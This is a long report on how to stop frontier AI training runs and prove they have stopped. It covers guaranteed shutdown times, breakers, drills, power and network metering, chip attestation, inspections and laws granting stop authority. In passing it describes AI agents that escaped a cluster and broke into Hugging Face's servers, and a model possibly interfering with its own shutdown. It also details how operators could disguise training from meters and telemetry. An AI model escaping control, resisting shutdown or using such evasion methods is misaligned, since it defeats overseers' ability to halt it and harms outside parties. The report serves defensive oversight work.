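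The company also offers ways to control agents from outside the GPU. Sentry, introduced in September 2026, runs on its BlueField-4 networking chips and, according to the company, can isolate a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI* reports that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, asked whether he would stop supplying a customer that was building dangerous AI, called the question hypothetical but answered yes. Ending deliveries would not affect the chips the customer already had.

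Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, supported hardware safety measures in a talk at the AI Infra Summit in September 2025, which Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*. The Next Platform's longer account, *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, quotes Ho as saying that safety "has to be built into the hardware", because models are "really devious" and current safety software assumes that people can pull the plug. He proposed putting the kill switches in the orchestration fabric, the layer that coordinates the machines in a cluster. For the chips themselves, he wanted sensors to detect unusual activity and protected areas to enforce safety rules. His talk therefore supports a faster command switch for the cluster's operator, and Control Room is closer to that idea than to a licence that an outside authorizer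 can withhold.

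## Whether a maximum shutdown time can be guaranteed

A developer can guarantee a maximum time for stopping the accelerators at a known site only if the last step is to open a breaker that is near the servers and works without the cluster's network. Cancelling the job and switching servers off remotely do less damage and usually work, but neither is guaranteed to finish within a set time. If an agent has left a process running on someone else's computer, the developer cannot guarantee when that process will stop.

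### Bounds and other figures

A bound is a time that a shutdown never exceeds as long as stated assumptions hold. Industrial engineers are strict about those assumptions. For example, the OPC Foundation defines *safety function response time*, for networked safety equipment, as the worst-case time from when a sensor acts until the machine is safe, even with errors or failures in the safety equipment itself. Most published figures for AI clusters are weaker than this.

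| Kind of figure | Example | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 31 seconds to stop jobs on 8,192 GPUs | Some jobs take much longer |
| High percentile | 99% of controllers respond within 0.8 seconds | 20 controllers out of 2,000 respond later |
| Configured timeout | Slurm waits 60 seconds after the kill signal | The process keeps running after Slurm gives up |
| Successful drill | One timed stop of the whole cluster | The next stop meets a fault that was absent before |
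| Bound | A worst case with stated assumptions | One of the assumptions turns out to be false |

OpenAI's figure of at most 35 seconds for Control Room is perhaps the closest thing to a published bound, but it covers only the model's output and holds only if nobody has tampered with the serving software. OpenAI's alert procedure includes two half-hour periods, but one is a target for the monitoring system and the other is expected of staff, so neither guarantees a maximum response time.

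### Process safety time

A guaranteed maximum shutdown time helps only if it is shorter than the time the hazard takes to cause harm, which industrial engineers call the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* cites IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The protective system has to respond within that period even under worst-case conditions. *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for industrial controllers, tells engineers always to assume the maximum response time. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* describes a similar concept in the car industry, the "fault tolerant time interval".

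The protective system cannot use the whole period, because it acts only when a measurement crosses a set limit, the trip point. The refining trade magazine PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), therefore separates the time before the trip point from the time left after it. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) counts only the time after the trip point, since engineers may not know when the original failure happened.

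The July attack on Hugging Face shows the difference between the two definitions. OpenAI's agents reached the internet 88 hours before they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. If the break-in counts as the harm, the process safety time was 88 hours by the IEC definition. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, the process safety time would have been more than 24 hours by Dearden's definition.

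OpenAI's two half hours and the scheduler's 100 seconds of configured limits add up to nearly 62 minutes. That is well under 24 hours, but far longer than the three minutes needed to copy Argonne's checkpoint over a 10-gigabit link or the ten seconds before an agent's next command. Nobody can yet calculate how soon an escaped agent will break into another company, the way a chemical engineer can calculate how soon a tank will overflow from its volume and the rate of flow, and a single incident isn't enough to establish the worst case.

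A common rule of thumb is to keep the response time below half the process safety time. Dearden considers this somewhat arbitrary. He thinks the margin should cover how much the equipment will slow down as valves stick and sensors get dirty. Over ten years, the rule allows for a slowdown of about 7% a year, compounded, which he calls disconcertingly high. He would add up the end-of-life response times of the sensor, the logic and the final device, such as a valve. The total must be less than the process safety time minus any delay caused by an imprecise trip point.

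Adding servers to a cluster abruptly lengthens its shutdown if the servers are powered off only a few at a time. A developer should therefore time the shutdown again after every expansion or major software change.

### The premises of a guarantee

The argument for a bound has five premises:

1. Every stage of the shutdown has a maximum duration.
2. Each stage happens only once, so the total is at most the sum of the maximums.
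3. The stop path does not depend on what it has to stop.
4. The operator knows every machine that belongs to the run.
5. Somebody has tested the shutdown at full scale.

The first four are enough for a bound if they are true. The test provides evidence that they are.

| Premise | Software | Remote power-off | Breaker near the servers | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for every stage | No, a stuck process can outlast the kill signal | No, a controller may never respond | Yes, if the breaker works | Yes, if licences have a maximum life in time |
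| Stages add up | Only with recovery software disabled | Only with repair software disabled | Yes, if no battery lies beyond the breaker | Yes, counting any licence the owner has held back |
| Independent stop path | No | Only with a separate network and passwords | Yes, if hard-wired or worked by hand | Mostly, but somebody must tell the authorizer to stop signing |
| All machines known | Job records may omit spares | Depends on the list of controllers | Depends on the electrical drawings | No need to find the chips, but older ones have no switch |
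| Full-scale test | No published result | No published result | No published result | Not built yet |

Wang and colleagues proved maximum response times for GPU programs on NVIDIA's small Jetson boards. Their proof assumes a complete list of the programs that need guarantees, with a known priority, a fixed processor core and a known longest running time for each. It also includes the time the GPU takes to switch between programs. A similar proof for the whole software path in a training cluster is unlikely, because the cluster has thousands of servers and a network between them, and in reinforcement learning the model starts programs that nobody has listed.

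Keeping track of every machine is difficult, even within one company. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to find and halt every copy of its research model. Barnett and colleagues treat locating chips as a precondition for an outside authority to shut them down. They consider tracking chip shipments feasible today, but say that location tracking built into the chips does not yet have a working prototype.

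Once an agent has left the cluster, the developer can still guarantee that the accelerators will stop, but it cannot guarantee the halted state.

### Thousands of servers

Suppose that each of 2,000 servers has a 99.9% chance of stopping within the time limit, and that the servers succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them stop in time is

0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135, or 13.5%

On average, two servers will be late. For a 99% chance that none is late, each server's chance of being late would have to be no more than 1 in 200,000.

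The weights in a synchronous run stop changing much sooner, within one training step of losing the first server. If the servers' stopping times are spread evenly between 1 and 31 seconds, the first will stop after about 1 second and the last after about 31. A run made of replicas, like Meta's, continues training until every replica has lost a server.

The shutdown time that matters depends on the hazard. If the concern is that the model is becoming more capable, it is usually enough for the first server to stop, provided that nothing restarts the run. If agents are attacking other computers, the operator has to wait for the last server that hosts rollouts or sandboxes to stop. If 100 of the 2,000 servers host them, the chance that all 100 stop in time is about 90%. A single late server with ten rollouts would still issue 60 commands a minute.

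### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but servers that have something in common can fail together. A broken switch in the management network cuts off every controller behind it. A firmware bug can affect every machine running the same version, and an expired password can lock the operator out of every controller at once.

If the 0.1% failure rate came entirely from one shared fault, the average number of late servers would still be two, but every server would stop in 999 emergencies out of 1,000 and none would stop in the other one. Real clusters fall somewhere between this case and fully independent failures. If only 5% of the failure rate came from shared faults, all 2,000 servers would stay on in one emergency out of 20,000, which would practically never happen if failures were fully independent.

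Stolen credentials are worse than a random fault because the intruder chooses when to use them. A low failure rate in ordinary operation is then weak evidence of how reliably a shutdown will work in an emergency. A system in training might also interfere with its own shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) raises this possibility for capable AI agents in general.

### Fallbacks with deadlines

Process plants layer their safeguards because any one of them can fail. In a diagram from the standard IEC 61511, reproduced by Purdue University, the first layers are process design and ordinary controls. The next are alarms and automatic shutdown, followed by emergency response at the plant and in the community.

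A developer could do the same with a software stop, a remote power-off and a breaker. The following example for 2,000 servers assumes that:

- the operator has already disabled recovery software;
- each server has a 0.1% chance of outlasting the software stop;
- each management controller has a 0.5% chance of not responding;
- the breakers fail in one emergency out of 1,000;
- the operator can open them remotely, below any batteries;
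- checking which servers are still on takes 10 seconds.

| Start | Action | Deadline | Average number of servers still on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Cancel the job through the scheduler | 100 s | 2 |
| 110 s | Switch off the remaining servers through their controllers | 140 s | 0.01 |
| 150 s | Open the breakers for any rack not confirmed off | 151 s | 0.00001 |

The maximum shutdown time is 151 seconds, and it depends almost entirely on the last row. The breakers open at 150 seconds whether or not the earlier steps have worked, and a server that doesn't respond to the check counts as still on. The first two steps reduce how often the site needs the breakers, in this example to about one emergency in 100.

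The deadlines have to be firm. If the software stop fails on all 2,000 servers, the remote power-off may take more than two minutes instead of 30 seconds, and an operator who waits for it to finish can no longer guarantee a maximum shutdown time. If the process safety time is shorter than 151 seconds, the operator should skip the first two steps and open the breakers immediately, which takes about a second.

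Shared faults limit how much the layers help. Suppose that in one further emergency out of 100, an intruder disables both the software stop and the remote power-off. The site then needs its breakers in about two emergencies out of 100, and the whole sequence fails in one out of 50,000. But if the breakers' remote controls are on the network the intruder controls, the sequence fails in about one emergency out of 100, or 500 times as often. Separating the breakers' controls from the cluster therefore prevents more failures than improving either of the first two steps. If staff have to open the breakers by hand, the maximum shutdown time includes the time they need to get there.

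### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with safety instrumented systems, which shut down equipment at refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. The engineers who design these systems have to show how fast the systems respond and how likely they are to fail when needed. IEC 61508 defines four levels of reliability. At the third level, a system that acts only in emergencies must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

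Regular tests are essential because a safety device can break without anyone noticing. For a single device, the average chance that it is already broken when an emergency comes is roughly

λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of unnoticed failures and T the time between tests. A breaker whose trip mechanism fails unnoticed once in 50 years has a 1% chance of being broken if staff test it every year, and about 10% if they test it every ten years. Where engineers are unsure how fast a device will slow down, Dearden suggests testing it after 3, 6 and 12 months, and lengthening the interval as they gain experience.

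Nuclear reactors are a stricter example. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the current stops, the rods drop into the core within a few seconds, so a power failure shuts the reactor down. Operators typically time the rods' fall after each refuelling. The design also allows for one stuck rod, because the safety analysis assumes that the most effective one fails to drop.

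Reactors have also had shared faults. In February 1983, both trip breakers at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open after an automatic shutdown signal, because the same type of part had stuck in each. The second breaker added little protection against this fault. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later, which worked because the manual stop used a different mechanism.

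A data centre can copy much of this. Opening a breaker near the servers has the same advantage as dropping the rods, because losing power is the safe outcome. The developer can also test the breakers on a schedule and plan for some to stick.

Other parts have no equivalent for AI training runs. Reactor engineers know how fast the hazard develops and how much heat the core gives off after shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to show fewer than one expected large-scale core meltdown in 10,000 years, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a training run. The hazard in a process plant also starts at a known site, whereas Perez classes AI agents as a distributed problem, in which stopping activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

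Ordinary equipment tests check for worn parts, so they would not show whether an attacker could defeat the system. The closest practice in AI is to let outsiders attack the safeguards. Axios reports that METR, an AI research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. The exercise tested Anthropic's ability to detect a problem but did not test its ability to stop a run.

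### Drills

No AI developer appears to have published the results of a drill that stopped a full training cluster. Data-centre operators may have tested power-offs on a similar scale, but a test of the electricity supply alone would not cover the scheduler, the recovery software or the agents.

The best public evidence on emergency drills concerns deployed models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, surveyed companies about which emergency measures they had in place. One option was at least one full live drill in the past 12 months. Neither xAI nor the Chinese company Zhipu AI selected it, though both reported successfully testing a return to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI selected none of the listed options, but wrote that it had used its rollback mechanism when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

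These answers may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. It also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, made one team responsible for safety drills, but the passage assigning that duty does not mention stopping a training run.

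Drills should include the people who give the order, because a fast mechanism is useless if nobody activates it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, his shirt tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although a marked stop button was beside them.

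Hastings-Woodhouse proposes drills for a hypothetical government AI project, modelled on US State Department exercises that aim to deliver urgent intelligence messages in under ten minutes. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a run through one designated person, but extending the pause would require senior approval. The US president could also order a halt but would have to go through the same person, because Hastings-Woodhouse recommends isolating the data centre from outside networks, which rules out a remote switch. Relying on one person creates a weak point, so the project should have a deputy on duty who can also carry out a halt order.

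A few successful drills don't show that a shutdown system is reliable. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes. Stopping 2,000 servers at once measures how each server behaves, but it is only one test of the faults they share. Developers therefore also need to test the breakers, controllers and scheduler separately, and to repeat the full drill with one of them deliberately disabled.

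The cost is modest for a company that can afford such a run. In the earlier example, an unplanned stop of 100,000 accelerators costs $500,000, about 0.1% of the $480 million in accelerator time for a 100-day run. A developer could hold the first drill before the main run begins, when it has no training progress to lose.

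## How to check that a run has stopped

A developer can use its own control software to check that a run has halted. A regulator or treaty inspector needs evidence that the developer cannot easily falsify. "The run has stopped" also combines four claims:

- these chips are idle;
- the run is not continuing elsewhere;
- it cannot resume unnoticed;
- it stopped within the stated time.

An inspector who correctly finds that all the chips in a hall are idle can still be wrong about whether the run has moved to another site, whether it will restart that night, and whether it took a minute or an hour to stop.

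The table compares six kinds of evidence. Its last column relies mainly on the feasibility ratings by Ansari and by Barnett and colleagues.

| Evidence | Time to an answer | Whom the inspector has to trust | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Seconds | The operator | Yes |
| Power readings | Seconds for a fall in power, minutes to recognise training | Whoever installs and guards the meter | Yes for the level of power; recognising training from a site's power is less mature |
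| Network traffic | Minutes to hours | Whoever builds and guards the taps | Traffic volumes, yes; a recorder both sides can trust is only a design |
| Attestation by the chips | Seconds | The chip maker | Partly; counting a chip's work reliably needs new hardware |
| Inspectors on site | Minutes if they are already there, otherwise hours or days | The inspectors | Yes |
| Sealed or removed equipment | At the next visit, or immediately with cameras | Whoever makes and applies the seals | Yes |

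### Scheduler logs

A scheduler records when each job started and ended and which servers it used. Cloud companies also keep billing records of chip-hours, power and network use, which Ansari considers the most immediately available form of monitoring. These records are easy to check, but the operator or an agent with administrator access can edit them.

Logs can also be wrong even when nobody has falsified them. Kubernetes may drop a forcibly deleted pod from its records while the pod's containers are still running, or still list a pod as "Terminating" on a server that has lost power. Logs are most useful as claims by the operator that an inspector can check against physical evidence. For example, if a server that the log lists as free is drawing full power, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy.

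### Power readings

A busy accelerator draws much more power than an idle one, so a power meter gives the quickest independent sign that a run has stopped. Distinguishing training from other work takes more detailed measurements.

The best experimental results are for a single chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw dips during the weight update, when the chip is limited by its memory.

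The 97% accuracy is for a different task, and recognising an idle chip is probably easier. The probe registers only fluctuations faster than 34 hertz, so it cannot measure the chip's overall power draw. An inspector checking a shutdown would also need an ordinary power meter.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. The other disguise mixed genuine inference with small updates to a few added weights, and the classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

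Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be difficult. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead consider one meter for a whole site. In a synchronous run, all the accelerators compute and then exchange data at the same time, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm, about once a second in their model. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
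2. Measure how strong each frequency is in each piece.
3. Search for a strong rhythm that drifts only slowly from one piece to the next.
4. Report training if the rhythm is stronger than a set threshold.

In simulations, a test that allowed for drift in a run's rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings of a site running inference. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A simpler test that didn't allow for drift detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 hertz.

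Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real multi-GPU site, and they searched only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. Meta's 20-second steps repeat at 0.05 hertz, so the method as tested could miss them unless shorter cycles within a step revealed the run. The method also relies on synchronous training, so the rhythm can disappear while rollouts continue. A halted site can trigger a false alarm because a GPU's power-control circuits can oscillate at a similar frequency.

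### Network traffic

A sudden end to network traffic between servers is good evidence that synchronous training has stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes taps on individual chips, which would be very difficult to install, from taps on the links between servers, which are easier to install but reveal less. A tap between servers would miss a job that fits inside one server.

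Some runs also go for long periods without network traffic. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, which was trained across distant sites that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. An inspector who watched the links between those sites for ten minutes would probably have concluded that training had stopped. Conversely, backups and monitoring tools produce traffic after a run has ended.

Traffic volume doesn't reliably identify the type of work either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that training and inference both benefit from fast links within a server. It gives a low rating to identifying a run by its chip count, because an operator can split a large job into small ones. According to Ansari, classifiers that combine power, network and chip activity have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only where operators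 were not trying to hide it.

For agents acting on outside systems, the most useful place to watch is the site's internet connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that copies all traffic in and out, stamps it with the time and stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator can later be asked to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. An absence of traffic at the gateway would show within minutes that agents inside had stopped sending commands, but not whether processes they had already started on other computers were still running.

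Taps that can send data could also help verify that a run cannot resume unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using them to check that most of a cluster's memory holds specified data, such as random numbers, which would leave little room for training. However, an operator could still keep a complete copy of the model's weights in the remaining memory or on a disk. At two bytes per weight, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 0.8 terabytes, which is less than 0.1% of the 1,280 terabytes of memory in a cluster of 16,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

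### Attestation by the chips

An attestation is a report that a chip signs with its own secret key, so an inspector can check which chip produced the report and that nobody has altered it. The H100 has such a key, built in at manufacture, and can already report on its firmware. To prove that a chip was idle, the report would also need a reliable count of the chip's operations.

The H100's existing counters are too easy to tamper with, but O'Gara and colleagues describe counters that can only go up and that keep their value without power. An inspector could read such a counter twice, and an unchanged number would show that the chip had done no work in between.

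A chip without power cannot sign an attestation. If 16,000 chips stop responding, they may be off, or somebody may have unplugged the network that carries their reports. A permanent counter would show which had happened, but only after the power returned.

Attestation also covers only the chips an inspector knows about. According to a 2025 source cited by Ansari, the protected mode of NVIDIA's GPUs did not yet work across several GPUs, though the company planned to add this. Ansari judges that attestation able to withstand a hostile government still needs research.

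Ordinary telemetry from the GPU's own sensors is available now but is much easier to fake. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference and 19 other workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the classifier's detection rate fell to about 43% against the hardest disguise. They consider it a bigger problem that the operator's software reports the readings. The operator could invent them or replay a recording of permitted work while a hidden job ran.

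### Inspectors and seals

Inspectors can check serial numbers, see which breakers are open and place their own meters. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to periodic visits or continuous monitoring of data centres, but inspections require many people, who take time to arrive. Inspectors can also misread what they see. Fans and indicator lights may stay on after a server's job has ended, and a dark hall may be only one of several that the run used.

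To guard against a restart after the visit, an inspector can seal an open breaker or remove power cables and network parts. A seal does not prevent anyone from closing the breaker, but a broken one is evidence that somebody did. An operator could also replace removed parts with spares, so with either method the inspector needs cameras or a meter to learn of a restart before the next visit.

The taxonomy of enforcement methods in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) includes switching off chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify, then continuously checking that they stay off. This makes it hard to resume the run unnoticed at that site, but it does not stop anyone from resuming it elsewhere from checkpoints already taken off-site.

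### Runs that continue elsewhere

Anyone with a checkpoint and enough chips can continue a run at another site. The quickest check is to look at power use at the developer's other known sites and its cloud suppliers. If it rises at one of them just as it falls at the original site, inspectors should look there next.

Hidden sites are a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into controlling monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect finding hidden sites to become unworkable first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, yet the eight proposals they compare focus less on this than on monitored sites.

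Cooling equipment usually makes a data centre recognisable in satellite images. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs an unusually large cooling plant for its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed if the owner deliberately conceals the site.

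A hidden copy running on 10,000 accelerators would still matter, because it could complete the earlier example of a 70-hour reinforcement-learning phase on 100,000 accelerators in about a month. Sales records might narrow the search, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. But none of this can rule out a hidden copy within minutes of an emergency stop.

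### A site whose power falls by 70%

Suppose the one-gigawatt site from the earlier example, with 600,000 accelerators, receives an order to stop. Within a minute, the meter reading at its grid connection falls from 1,000 megawatts to 300.

Kimpson and colleagues use illustrative figures of 250 watts of constant overhead for an accelerator board and up to 850 watts more for computation. If the whole site followed the same ratio, it would draw about 227 megawatts when idle. The other 73 megawatts could come from cooling that has not yet slowed down, or from about 56,000 accelerators running at full speed. If the operator has switched the other servers off completely, as many as 180,000 accelerators could still be running.

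| Explanation | Has the run halted at this site? | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| All chips are idle and the cooling is slowing down | Probably | Power continues to fall towards 227 MW |
| Some replicas are still training | No | Some rows draw full power and their servers exchange data |
| 40% of the servers are off and the rest are waiting in a stalled collective operation | No | The remaining rows draw about half power, with little traffic |
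| The power brake has slowed every chip | No | Attested clock speeds are low, but traffic continues |
| 70% of the load has switched to batteries or generators | No | Meters below the batteries show no fall |
| The trainer has ended but rollouts continue | No | Sandboxes still send traffic out of the site |
| The job has ended and filler work is smoothing the fall in power | Yes | The job's processes are gone and the filler tapers off as planned |
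| The run has paused and will resume by itself | No | Power rises again, or a restart is waiting in the scheduler |

The inspector should first read the power meters for each row, downstream of any batteries. These show which rows are still working, even if they have switched to backup power. The inspector should then check traffic leaving the site, because agents can still be active while using little power. Job records and a site visit can then distinguish filler work from training. None of this evidence would rule out a copy of the run at another site.

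### The case for a cheap meter and against relying on it

A meter is attractive because an inspector can fit one to an existing site, own it and guard it against tampering. It doesn't reveal the model's weights, and the inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's software. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training from a meter, and only extreme variation in the work per step defeated their method. This hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

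The same three researchers also make the case against relying on power alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much hidden work could fit under a given reading. The energy used per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A small amount of wasteful work can therefore draw the same power as a large amount of efficient work. As a share of the site's capacity, the energy limit on hidden work is

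h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

where

- h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses;
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation;
- r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation;
- ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy that the site uses for everything except computing;
- C is the number of operations the site could do in the period.

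In the worst case, based on measurements on A100s, the meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity. This figure also allows for the time left free on the chips, and it can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a faster number format. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%. With the most restrictions on the operator, such as rerunning the declared work to measure its energy, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

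These figures are too pessimistic for a complete stop, because with no declared work h is zero and only the overhead term remains. That term can still be large at a big site. If the inspector knows only that the idle site should draw between 220 and 240 megawatts, an operator could use the 20-megawatt difference to run about 15,500 accelerators, almost as many as were used to train Llama 3.

An order to open the breakers removes most of the uncertainty about whether a run has stopped, because a meter downstream of them should then read zero. That reading is strong evidence that the chips have stopped, as long as there is no battery downstream of the meter. A reading from the grid connection of an idling site is only a reason to look further.

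### Checking the shutdown time

To check a claim that a run stopped in 31 seconds, an inspector needs the time of the order and the time when the last part of the run ended. If the clock that recorded the order is 20 seconds ahead of the one that recorded the halt, the shutdown will appear to have taken 11 seconds. An operator who controls either clock could create this error on purpose.

The meter also has to be fast enough. A meter that takes two readings a second adds half a second of uncertainty, but a utility meter that records only 15-minute totals cannot distinguish a 31-second shutdown from one that took ten minutes. Even a fast meter records only when the power fell, so the time the last sandbox ended has to be recorded separately.

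An inspector could avoid relying on the operator by using a meter with its own clock and sending the shutdown order through a channel that records the time. Clocks inside the chips would need protection. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might speed them up or slow them down by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

Some records have to be made before the emergency. Without an existing list of the run's servers, including spares, the operator can leave out the ones that stopped late. An earlier measurement of the site when idle is also needed to know what reading to expect after a shutdown. Logs written or edited afterwards are weak evidence because the operator already knows which times would look good. Sending a hash of the logs to an outsider every minute would expose later changes, but not entries that were false when written.

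A sudden power cut can erase the record of when it happened. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could save its operation count once an hour, since writing to permanent memory too often wears it out. If the power fails between saves, the count could miss up to an hour of work. To prevent this, they propose a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save.

A drill may measure the stopping time more accurately than a real emergency would, because everyone can synchronise clocks and prepare the records beforehand. But it is weaker evidence of what would happen in an emergency, because staff are ready, the operator may have chosen a healthy cluster, and no agent is interfering. An unannounced drill on a run chosen by the inspector would be a better test of speed. However, an operator ordered to abandon a $480 million run for good would have reason to delay the stop or continue the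 run elsewhere, and even an unannounced drill would give it little such reason because the run could restart afterwards.

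## What laws and bills require, and who may order a stop

At the end of November 2026, no US statute expressly let an official halt an AI training run. A developer can stop its own run without anyone's permission, so the law matters mainly when a developer refuses, hesitates or has never built a reliable way to stop. Of two bills before Congress, one would require developers to keep a working off switch and the other would let the government suspend training, but neither clearly does both.

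### What existing law covers

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. He proposes that the law require a working way to interrupt an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. He also wants an emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure layer.

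Perez finds that US state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a system. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, does not settle who may order a halt either. That month, the government used an export-control directive to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. The missing element was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it for informational, economic and societal harms, and the technical means for physical harms and agentic systems. Two language models classified the incidents, and few of the incidents can have involved training runs, so the results are only a rough guide here. They still suggest that legal authority to order a stop would achieve little against runaway agents unless the developer had also built the means to carry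 out the order.

### Five questions for each instrument

| Instrument | Does it cover training? | Who may order a stop? | On what evidence? | Within what time? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Yes | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sues | Conditions the developer wrote down beforehand | "Promptly" | An outside auditor, once a year |
| EU AI Act, stop-button clause | No | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | No limit | Mostly the provider, before sale |
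| Korea, emergency shutdown | Possibly | The head of a central government agency | Urgent danger to life or health | No limit | Nobody specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Not expressly | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | No limit | The department |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Set in each order | Nobody specified |

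California's SB 1047 dealt with training most directly. It would have required developers to build the capability for a "full shutdown" before training a covered model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training, along with the operation of the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. Companies that run large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using for such a model, so a cloud provider could have acted if its customer did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

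SB 1047's definition is narrower than the halted state. It does not cover preventing a restart or stopping any process that an agent has started on a machine the developer does not control.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The requirement lets a hospital or an employer stop a product it uses, but it does not apply to training runs, because the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model also concerns the model's availability on the market.

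Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is broader. The head of a central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has a justified reason not to. The provision covers developers of the technology as well as service providers, so it could plausibly extend to a training run. But because the harm must be urgent, the provision is poorly suited to stopping a model that is only becoming more capable.

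China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service, but they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Separately, China's Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency. That could cut AI agents off from the internet while the accelerators kept running. In Britain, ministers might use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations to prohibit specified activities. The Act was not drafted with data centres in mind, and ministers would have to show that the situation threatened serious damage.

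### The two July bills

Members of the House introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

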